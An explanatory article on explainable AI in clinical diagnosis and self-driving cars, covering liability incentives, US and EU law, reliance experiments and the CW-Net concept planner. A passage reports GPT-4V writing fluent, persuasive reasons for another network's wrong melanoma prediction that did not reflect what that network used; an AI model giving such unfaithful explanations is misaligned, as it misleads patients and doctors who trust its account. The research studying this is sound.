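If the Oracle is right with probability p, agreeing has an expected cost of (1 − p)S and disagreeing has an expected cost of pL. Agreeing is cheaper whenever

p > S / (S + L)

If she would bear half the liability for a shared mistake, S is L/2 and the threshold is one third. Even if she would bear all of it, the threshold is one half, and a hospital is unlikely to buy a system that is wrong more often than it is right. A doctor who wants to avoid liability should therefore always agree with the system. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, the practice of choosing tests or treatments to avoid lawsuits rather than because the patient needs them.

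This calculation assumes that the doctor has no opinion of her own. Suppose instead that she has examined the patient and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the Oracle is right. If S, her loss from agreeing with a wrong diagnosis, is half of L, her loss from rejecting a correct one, then her expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5L = 0.30L if she agrees and 0.40L if she disagrees. She therefore has less to lose by following a diagnosis that she believes is probably wrong.

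With the AI Colleague, the doctor bears the full cost of any mistake, because the explanation gave her the means to detect it. If she always agrees, her expected cost is (1 − p)L. If she checks each diagnosis, it is

(1 − d)(1 − p)L + wpL

where d is the chance that she detects an error and w is the chance that she wrongly rejects a correct diagnosis. Wei and colleagues assume that d = kpE and w = (1 − k)(1 − pE). Here k is the doctor's diligence and E is the quality of the explanation, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a system that is right 70 per cent of the time and a doctor with a diligence of 0.8, the costs are:

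| Quality of explanation | Always agreeing | Checking each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30L | 0.17L |
| 0.5 | 0.30L | 0.31L |

Only a good explanation makes it worth a doctor's while to think for herself. This assumes that better explanations help doctors detect errors, but Wei and colleagues offer no measurements to support that. If a convincing explanation makes her less likely to notice an error, d falls as the explanation seems to improve, and she bears all the consequences of a mistake that the explanation encouraged.

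Wei and colleagues say that explanations also benefit manufacturers by moving liability to the doctor, so once a system is accurate enough for certification, its maker gains more from explaining it than from improving it further. A vendor might therefore add heat maps mainly to protect itself. Wei and colleagues would hold the manufacturer responsible if an explanation didn't match what the system had done and a diligent doctor could not have known. To use this rule, a doctor or patient would need access to the model to show the mismatch.

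Patients in Europe have rarely taken manufacturers to court. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They expect patients to sue the doctor or hospital if a defect is too difficult to prove. A new EU directive may change this for software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, by letting courts presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

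### What American law requires

US law doesn't generally require a clinical decision aid to explain its outputs. It gives developers a reason to provide explanations, because some software that does so escapes regulation as a medical device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
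- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she need not rely primarily on them.

CheXNet could never qualify for exemption from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scrutiny, however well its results were explained, because it analyses images. Its makers would have to satisfy the FDA that it was safe and effective, but they could do so without making it interpretable. American law therefore accepts something like London and Shah's view for devices, and requires a reviewable basis only from software exempt from this scrutiny.

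The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how they validated it. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing information. Much of this material describes the system as a whole, and developers can supply it without a heat map or an importance score. The 2026 version is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Urgent alerts generally fall outside the exemption because the FDA doesn't expect a professional to have time for an independent review in an emergency.

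### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the person whose data a system uses. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's likely consequences.

The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how different data would have changed the result, might be. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information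 to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

The right mainly concerns decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A doctor who considers an aid's output with other evidence makes the decision herself, so her patient usually can't rely on the right. But in an earlier case, C-634/21, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A patient could make the same argument about a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a risk score.

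The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mostly imposes duties on the companies that provide high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. As Bagave and colleagues note, it treats healthcare AI as high-risk. More exactly, the Act as adopted covers AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body, as well as certain listed uses such as emergency triage. Three of its articles concern explanations:

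| Article | Who benefits | What it requires | Does it cover an AI diagnostic device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The hospital | A system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output, with instructions that state its accuracy and limitations | Yes, if the device is high-risk |
| 14 | The person overseeing the system | A design that lets her understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against over-reliance and overrule it | Yes, if the device is high-risk |
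| 86 | The person affected | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Only if it also has a listed use, such as emergency triage |

Article 13 doesn't require an explanation of every output. The instructions must describe a system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". This wording allows a provider to argue that good documentation and training let doctors interpret a probability correctly.

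Article 86 is the only article that entitles the patient to an explanation, and it doesn't cover most clinical decision aids. A patient can't use it to dispute a diagnosis that a doctor made with the help of a neural network that reads X-rays, because the list of uses it covers doesn't include medical devices as such. A patient could use it if triage software placed her at the back of the queue in an emergency department and the decision seriously affected her. She would be entitled to learn the software's role and the main elements of the decision, which may be less than a full account of the model's calculation.

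Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so patients will probably get little use from it before December 2027. Until then, a European patient who wants to know why a doctor followed a decision aid has to rely mainly on data protection law, national rules about consent and medical records, and the doctor's own duty to explain her decision.

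## How explanations change doctors' decisions

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system should guard against relying on it too much, and many people argue that doctors need to know the system's reasons to do this. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors AI advice with and without explanations and counting the doctors' mistakes.

Doctors over-rely on a system when they follow its wrong outputs, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct ones. Their reliance is appropriate when they do neither. An experiment has to measure both errors, because a doctor can avoid under-reliance by accepting every output and over-reliance by ignoring the system.

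When a doctor's final diagnosis matches a wrong AI output, she may have relied on the AI too much, or she may have made the same mistake alone. Careful researchers therefore ask for a diagnosis both before and after showing the AI's output. Suppose a doctor is wrong at first in 20 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the correct answer in 12 of them. She is right at first in eight cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps her answer in five. She has accepted good advice 60 per cent of the time and resisted bad advice about 63 per cent of the time. A useful explanation should raise at least one of these figures without lowering the other.

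An explanation can increase a doctor's trust in a system and her confidence in her own diagnosis without changing how often that diagnosis is right. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured trust, reliance and performance separately when clinicians used images to estimate how far a pregnancy had advanced.

### When the average hides the errors

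Suppose an AI system is right in 90 per cent of cases. Without explanations, doctors make the correct diagnosis in 90 per cent of the cases where it is right and 50 per cent of those where it is wrong. With explanations, the figures are 95 and 30 per cent. For 1,000 patients, the numbers of correct diagnoses are:

| | AI right (900 patients) | AI wrong (100 patients) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
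| Without explanations | 810 | 50 | 860 |
| With explanations | 855 | 30 | 885 |
| Accepting every output | 900 | 0 | 900 |

Explanations raise doctors' accuracy from 86 to 88.5 per cent, which means 25 fewer wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. But when the AI is wrong, explanations increase the number of wrong diagnoses from 50 to 70. If these 20 extra errors are, on average, more than 2.25 times as harmful as the 45 errors that explanations prevent, patients are worse off overall.

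The result also depends on how good the AI is. If it is right in a proportion p of cases, explanations change accuracy by

0.05p − 0.20(1 − p) = 0.25p − 0.20

At p = 0.8, doctors are right in 82 per cent of cases with or without explanations. At p = 0.75, explanations lower accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. Explanations that improved accuracy elsewhere could therefore reduce it at a hospital whose patients are unlike those in the training data, even if its doctors reacted to them in the same way.

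*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the risk that persuasive explanations lead clinicians to trust wrong advice. Readers can easily miss this effect in a trial that reports only average accuracy.

### Chest X-rays and deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps would help clinicians notice a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician was due to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions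 from a deliberately biased one. The team randomly chose which clinicians would also see heat maps.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who saw the bones highlighted instead of the lungs had good reason to reject the prediction.

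Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The models changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to bias, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a recovery of 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the experiment rules out a full recovery. It is strong evidence against relying on doctors to spot biased models from heat maps, even when the maps highlight the wrong part of the body.

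One possible reason is that doctors don't look more closely at an explanation when the advice is bad. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes 19 intensive-care doctors who made prescribing decisions in a hospital's simulation suite. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not pay noticeably more attention to the accompanying explanations. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much they had looked at them, which is a reason to be wary of studies that only ask doctors for their opinions.

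In 2022, another experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Each of 220 American doctors, including 132 radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant called ChestAId. The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two. Some doctors saw boxes around the supposedly important parts of the image, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

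When the AI's advice was right, doctors shown boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for doctors shown comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boxes also led doctors to agree with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct. The doctors did not rate either kind of explanation as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect on their own behaviour.

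The same X-rays appeared with correct advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others, which shows how much the advice mattered. One patient had a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. All 75 doctors who received this diagnosis with a box got it right, but only three of the 23 who received a box and a wrong diagnosis (a thickened patch on the lining of the lung) did. Nobody recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and every doctor received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none. Radiologists also drew the boxes and chose the comparison images by hand, so the results show how doctors react to well-made explanations, not to the output of a real explanation method.

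### More trust, but little more accuracy

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of explanations raising doctors' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. It describes a system that distinguished melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles by looking for features that dermatologists use. The system predicted melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features, such as black dots near the edge or a thick network of lines. Its explanation named the features and outlined them on the image.

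In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases, first alone, then with the system's predictions, and finally with its predictions and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and moles they identified correctly, was 66.2 per cent in the first phase, 72.3 in the second and 73.2 in the third. Only the first increase was statistically significant. From the second phase to the third, however, their confidence in their diagnoses rose by 12 per cent and their trust in the system by nearly 18 per cent.

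Every clinician saw the explanations last, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice. Their trust was also poorly matched to the system's reliability. In the last phase, the system showed how certain it was, but the average trust score was 6.95 for its confident predictions and 6.96 for its uncertain ones. Agreement with its wrong predictions rose from 63.0 to 67.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant but was in the direction expected from the white box paradox.

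Experience seemed to affect how much the explanations helped. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a special magnifier, gained more from them. Those who rarely performed dermoscopy did best with predictions alone, and their accuracy fell most when they also saw explanations. Experts may be better able to check whether a feature cited in an explanation, such as black dots, is really there.

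A later experiment with 76 dermatologists was more favourable to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that they raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with a standard AI system, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 36 images if melanomas and moles are equally common. Explanations that name familiar features may therefore help specialists a little, but in both studies they helped much less than Chanda and colleagues found that adding the AI itself did.

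Results elsewhere are also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and 88.5 per cent with predictions and heat maps, but the increase from adding heat maps was not significant. The review rated only eight of its included studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

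Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count weights small and large studies equally, but it still makes a large, general benefit unlikely. The review also found that explanations sometimes lowered trust, including when they accompanied incorrect advice, which doctors should trust less.

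### Brain scans and under-reliance

The early experiments focused on wrong advice rather than on correct advice that doctors ignored. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* that found under-reliance to be the bigger problem. The trial appears to be the one described earlier in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024).

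Gaube and colleagues asked 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including other doctors and medical trainees, to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction and marks on the image. The AI was right in 80 per cent of cases. Readers often rejected correct advice when they were uncertain, and this reduced their performance more than following wrong advice did. The marks made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

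Under-reliance may have done more harm partly because the AI was usually right. It was correct on 40 of the 50 scans, so readers had 40 chances to reject correct advice and only ten to follow wrong advice. If a reader rejected 15 per cent of the correct outputs and followed 40 per cent of the wrong ones, under-reliance would cause six errors and over-reliance four, even though she was much worse at handling wrong advice. If the AI were less accurate and her rates stayed the same, under-reliance would cause fewer errors and over-reliance more.

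Yesil also reports that correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. With such advice, a reader who would be right 80 per cent of the time alone would be right about 88 per cent of the time. But the figure doesn't measure how much explanations improve accuracy in ordinary use, despite the article's title, because it leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong and combines the effect of the marks with that of the prediction. The marks didn't save a significant amount of time, perhaps because readers had to check them.

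### Fluent explanations for doctors and the public

Language models can now explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with other kinds in two experiments, one with the public and one with doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

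In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was always right about ten images and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text from GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images. On average, AI advice raised accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent.

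Accuracy rose most on average with written explanations, though the overall differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. Written explanations also did the most damage when the AI was wrong. The last column of this table is a calculation that assumes people would react in the same way to a much less accurate AI:

| What participants saw | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change | Overall change if AI were right half the time |
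|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | −3.0 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | −3.9 |

All changes are in percentage points. The pattern resembles the invented example, in which explanations raise the average and make the AI's errors more dangerous. Written explanations had the largest average gain only because the AI was right much more often than wrong. Poor written explanations also persuaded people. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable among explanations that dermatologists had rated low in quality.

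GPT-4V received another network's prediction and wrote reasons for it, so its text was not evidence of what that network had used. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so someone without training could easily find this explanation convincing. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent account takes less effort to accept than a heat map, which the viewer has to interpret.

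In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in each image from a wide range of skin conditions. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. AI advice raised this by more than 21 percentage points overall. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

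Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resisted it by using their own expertise. That may be true, but the doctors' low starting accuracy makes it hard to tell. Following wrong advice doesn't lower a doctor's accuracy on a case she would have got wrong anyway. If she started with the correct diagnosis in 11.5 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, her accuracy on those cases could fall by only 11.5 percentage points, even if the AI misled her every time.

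The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. The team classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5 per cent chance of being right about each image would have a 78 per cent chance (0.885²) of being wrong about two images that the AI got wrong. She might then be classed as deferential even though the AI had never influenced her. Comparing participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's advice would be a better test.

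Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which is further evidence that expertise matters. Written explanations also made doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist, even if the explanation doesn't improve her own diagnosis.

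Half of the experiment's conditions asked participants for their own diagnosis before showing the AI's answer, and half showed the AI's answer at the start. Final accuracy was about the same overall, but with written explanations, the share of doctors classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Zewe reports a suggestion that software should make users commit to a hypothesis and then point out other possibilities. This might reduce over-reliance, but it would take time and could make under-reliance worse if doctors became attached to their first idea.

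The format of a language model's explanation may also matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists diagnosed best, and relied on advice more appropriately, when the model explained its reasoning step by step. Lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors are used to such lists. This may be because specialists can check the steps, while a list can make a wrong diagnosis look as if it has already been judged better than the alternatives.

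### Telling doctors where the AI tends to fail

A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI system's output may benefit more from knowing how often the system is right about similar patients than from knowing why it produced that output. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) describes an experiment with 272 people that tested five ways of telling users how well an AI performs. Users made better decisions when told how well the AI had performed on similar past cases, and this information was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling users its overall accuracy, the most common method in practice, did not improve their decisions.

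For example, a pneumonia detector might be right for 90 per cent of all patients but only 60 per cent of those with scarred lungs. Unlike the first figure, the second gives a doctor reason to examine a patient with scarred lungs more carefully, though it doesn't explain how the network reached its answer. Shah argues that a good record can be enough for a doctor to act on, but this example shows that the record must come from patients like hers.

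Someone has to decide which patients count as similar. If the software matches patients by age but its errors depend on the scanner, the accuracy figure will be misleading. A narrow match may also leave too few cases to estimate accuracy well. If the software was right in six out of ten cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 85 per cent.

The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. According to the paper, this suggests that people learn when to rely on a system by seeing its results rather than from explanations. If so, asking doctors whether an explanation helped them understand the AI is a poor way to find out whether the explanation improved their decisions.

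### What patients prefer

Patients may want an explanation for reasons other than accuracy, such as deciding whether to accept a treatment or contest a diagnosis. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which doctors and people standing in for patients considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what causes a result and how. The people standing in for patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

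*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 118 non-experts saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of attribution. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. A hospital could reasonably use such findings to choose how to present information to patients, but satisfaction doesn't show that an explanation is true or helps someone recognise a wrong diagnosis. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, members of the public also did well on average with GPT-4V's explanations, but those explanations misled them most.

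Columbia DBMI suggests that when patients consult AI before an appointment, it would be safer for the AI to help them describe what they have noticed and learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. Doctors can more easily help a patient who arrives with questions than one who is certain of a wrong diagnosis.

### The trial that is missing

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people judge images or written cases and a mistake harms nobody. Participants also saw AI errors unusually often. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a deliberately biased model supplied half of the predictions. A doctor on a ward might use a system for weeks without noticing an error. Over that time, the doctor could become less watchful than the participants, or learn the system's weaknesses better than they could.

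To settle whether explanations help, researchers would need to measure patient outcomes in trials in real care. They could randomly assign hospitals or wards to use the same AI with or without explanations, and include a third group without AI to show whether the system helps at all. For a cancer detector, they might count deaths, cancers found late and unnecessary biopsies. They should report results separately for cases in which the AI was wrong, because explanations could cause more harm in those cases even if average accuracy clearly improved.

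Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that explanations reduce doctors' accuracy from 50 to 30 per cent when the AI is wrong, as in the invented example. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

cases in which the AI is wrong. If it is wrong about one patient in ten, that means 900 patients in each group. Detecting a smaller fall, from 50 to 45 per cent, would take about 15,600. The numbers would be higher still in practice, because patients treated by the same doctor or on the same ward are not independent.

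Researchers would also have to find out when the AI had been wrong. If the doctor and the AI both classify a mole as harmless, the doctor won't normally send it to a laboratory, and a missed melanoma may not be discovered for years. The trial would therefore have to follow patients who were thought to be healthy, and have specialists who had not seen the AI's output make the final diagnosis.

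## Explaining a self-driving car to the people who test, supervise and ride in it

A doctor can usually take a few minutes over a doubtful X-ray, but a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres a second. Someone inside who wants to know why it has just braked may have no time to read an explanation and no way to act on it. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), who works for the driverless-car company Motional, describes the same unexpected stop from the perspectives of a driver, a robotaxi passenger and a test engineer.

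The engineer can do the most with an explanation. She can replay the recording, remove an object from the road, drive the same stretch again and then change the planner. For her, an explanation may be worth having even if it takes an hour to interpret.

A driver who supervises an assistance system has no time to read an explanation in an emergency, so explanations help him mainly by improving his mental model, his idea of how the car behaves and why. If he knows that the car tends to brake beside parked vans, he can be ready for it to brake the next time he sees one. A wrong mental model can be dangerous even when the car has behaved well so far, because the driver may trust the car in a situation it can't handle.

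A robotaxi passenger can't take over, but an explanation might help her decide whether to wait, call the company or get out. It might also affect whether she orders another ride. Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking* cites a 2023 survey by the American motoring organisation AAA in which 9 per cent of people trusted self-driving cars and 68 per cent feared them. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to reassure passengers, but a false explanation could do that as well as a true one.

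### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Most research on explaining self-driving cars has used simulators, surveys or a human driver pretending to be the machine. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and Motional tested explanations in a real self-driving car (*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, *Nature*, September 2026). Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), turns an existing planner into a kind of concept bottleneck model, whose decisions have to pass through named concepts.

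The original planner receives a description of the scene from the car's perception system and works as follows:

1. A generator, G, proposes 143 smooth paths along the route. A scene encoder, H, adds three more, which makes 146 candidates.
2. H also summarises the scene as a list of numbers, h.
3. Another encoder, E, combines h with each candidate path τᵢ to produce a second list of numbers, zᵢ.
4. A reward layer, R, turns each zᵢ into a score, which is higher the more the path resembles what a human driver would do.

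The car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned to score paths by applying inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's likely goals from their choices, to 80 hours of expert driving.

Nobody can read the numbers in zᵢ. Kenny and colleagues therefore removed R and put two new parts in its place. A concept classifier, C, converts zᵢ into values for eight or ten concepts, depending on the version, and a new reward layer, R′, scores the path from those values alone:

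chosen path = argmaxᵢ R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The concepts include "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" (within three metres), "close to cyclist", "intersection" and "slow". A screen in the car shows each concept's value for the chosen path as a percentage.

During training, G, H and E stayed frozen, and only C and R′ changed. The team minimised the average of two losses:

L = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

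The first loss is high when the classifier's output disagrees with the labels for the scenario. The second is high when R′ selects a different path from the original planner, so CW-Net learns to copy that planner, including its mistakes. The two training sets contained 500,000 and three million scenarios. In simulated driving on nuPlan, a large planning benchmark, CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent.

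A small invented example shows how a concept can decide what the car does. Suppose there are only two paths and two concepts, and the reward is a simple weighted sum. (In the real system, R′ is a small neural network.)

reward = −2 × (approaching stopped vehicle) − 0.5 × (slow)

| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Slow | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive on | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.85 |
| B: brake | 0.60 | 0.90 | −1.65 |

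Path B has the higher reward, so the car brakes and the screen displays "approaching stopped vehicle: 60%". If an engineer sets that concept to zero for both paths, the rewards become −0.05 and −0.45 and the car drives on, which shows that the concept caused the braking.

But suppose the concept had been 0.90 for both paths. The rewards would be −1.85 and −2.25, so the car would drive on while the screen showed 90 per cent. In this example, a concept affects the choice only if its value differs between the paths, and the driver sees the values for only one path. A concept with a high percentage is therefore not always the reason for a decision.

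### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues first tried CW-Net on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and an engineer and a researcher on board. They planned only the general activities for each day and waited for the car to do something odd. Before and after considering the concepts, the drivers described what they thought was happening. According to Tomov, the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps that the explanations could reveal.

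In one place, the car repeatedly stopped just before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen indicated that the car was close to another vehicle, and there were parked cars beside it. When the driver took over, moved farther away from them and switched self-driving back on, the value for "close to another vehicle" fell and the car moved off. This supports the explanation that the parked cars caused the stops, although moving the car changed more than its distance from them. Removing the parked cars would have been a cleaner test.

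Elsewhere, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But shortly before each stop, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose, although the road ahead was empty. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same pattern of speed and concept values, so the cone was not the cause. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the planner had matched the scene to training examples that contained a stopped vehicle.

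The third surprise involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed the low value and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time. An observer who saw only the stops would naturally have assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist.

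The driver's extra caution was justified, though watching only the car's behaviour would probably have led to the opposite conclusion. The low reading was only a clue that the planner had not taken account of the cyclist, because the reading would have been the same if the planner had done so but the concept classifier had failed to recognise it. Engineers had to examine the software to find out which had happened.

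### Testing the explanations on more people

The track tests involved very few drivers, so Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the same three events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and rated their confidence. They then watched the recording again with the concepts displayed and answered the same questions.

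The explanations improved the mental models of eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others. A mental model counted as improved if the person switched to the right reason, became more confident in it or became less confident in the wrong one. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions. Everyone saw the version without explanations first, so the second viewing may itself have helped them. The task was also fairly easy once the screen showed one of the two possible reasons.

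A larger online study addressed the first problem with a separate control group. Its clips came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a human drove the car while CW-Net ran in the background, because the planner was too experimental to control the car in traffic. The team chose moments when the human happened to drive as the planner had on the track, for example by getting stuck beside other vehicles. Viewers were therefore explaining a human's driving, although their task was to explain a self-driving car's behaviour.

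Of the 100 people recruited, 99 passed the attention checks. The 51 in the experimental group saw the concepts, and the 48 in the control group saw the car's speed and steering. Six of the 12 clips contained surprising behaviour. Each clip ended with a blank screen and six two-choice questions. Four were on perception (what the car takes as input), one was on comprehension (why it is behaving this way) and one was on projection (what it would do if something changed).

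The table gives the difference between the groups as Cohen's d, the gap between their average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive number means the group with explanations did better.

| Type of question | Surprising clips | Unsurprising clips |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.290 | 0.085 |
| Comprehension | 0.996 | −0.514 |
| Projection | 0.606 | −0.142 |

All three differences for surprising clips were statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.606 means that a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person from the control group on projection about two times in three. For perception the figure is about four in five, but some of that advantage may come from participants reading the answer off the screen.

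The explanations may well have made ordinary behaviour harder to understand. For unsurprising clips, chance alone would produce a gap as large as −0.514 only about once in 80 experiments with groups of this size. None of the differences for these clips was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but that is too little to support Kenny and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations did no harm there. Since most driving is ordinary, a supervising driver might lose more understanding in ordinary moments than he gains in the rare surprising ones. A bigger study with more everyday clips would settle whether the explanations do harm.

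The control group also saw no alternative explanation of the car's decisions. Kenny and colleagues say they knew of no other method that makes this type of planner interpretable by design. Their results therefore support the view that showing people concepts is better than showing them nothing, but don't establish that CW-Net is better than a simpler warning.

### How faithful the concepts are

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because R′ takes only the concept values as input. In MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny says this "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". For the main design, it does guarantee that the displayed numbers went into the decision, but it is less certain that the labels describe those numbers accurately.

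On scenarios excluded from training, the classifier caught 77 per cent of the cases in which a concept was present, on average across concepts, but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct. The mean F1 score, which combines these two measures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.31. The F1 score reached 0.82 for "slow" and was close to zero for "close to cyclist".

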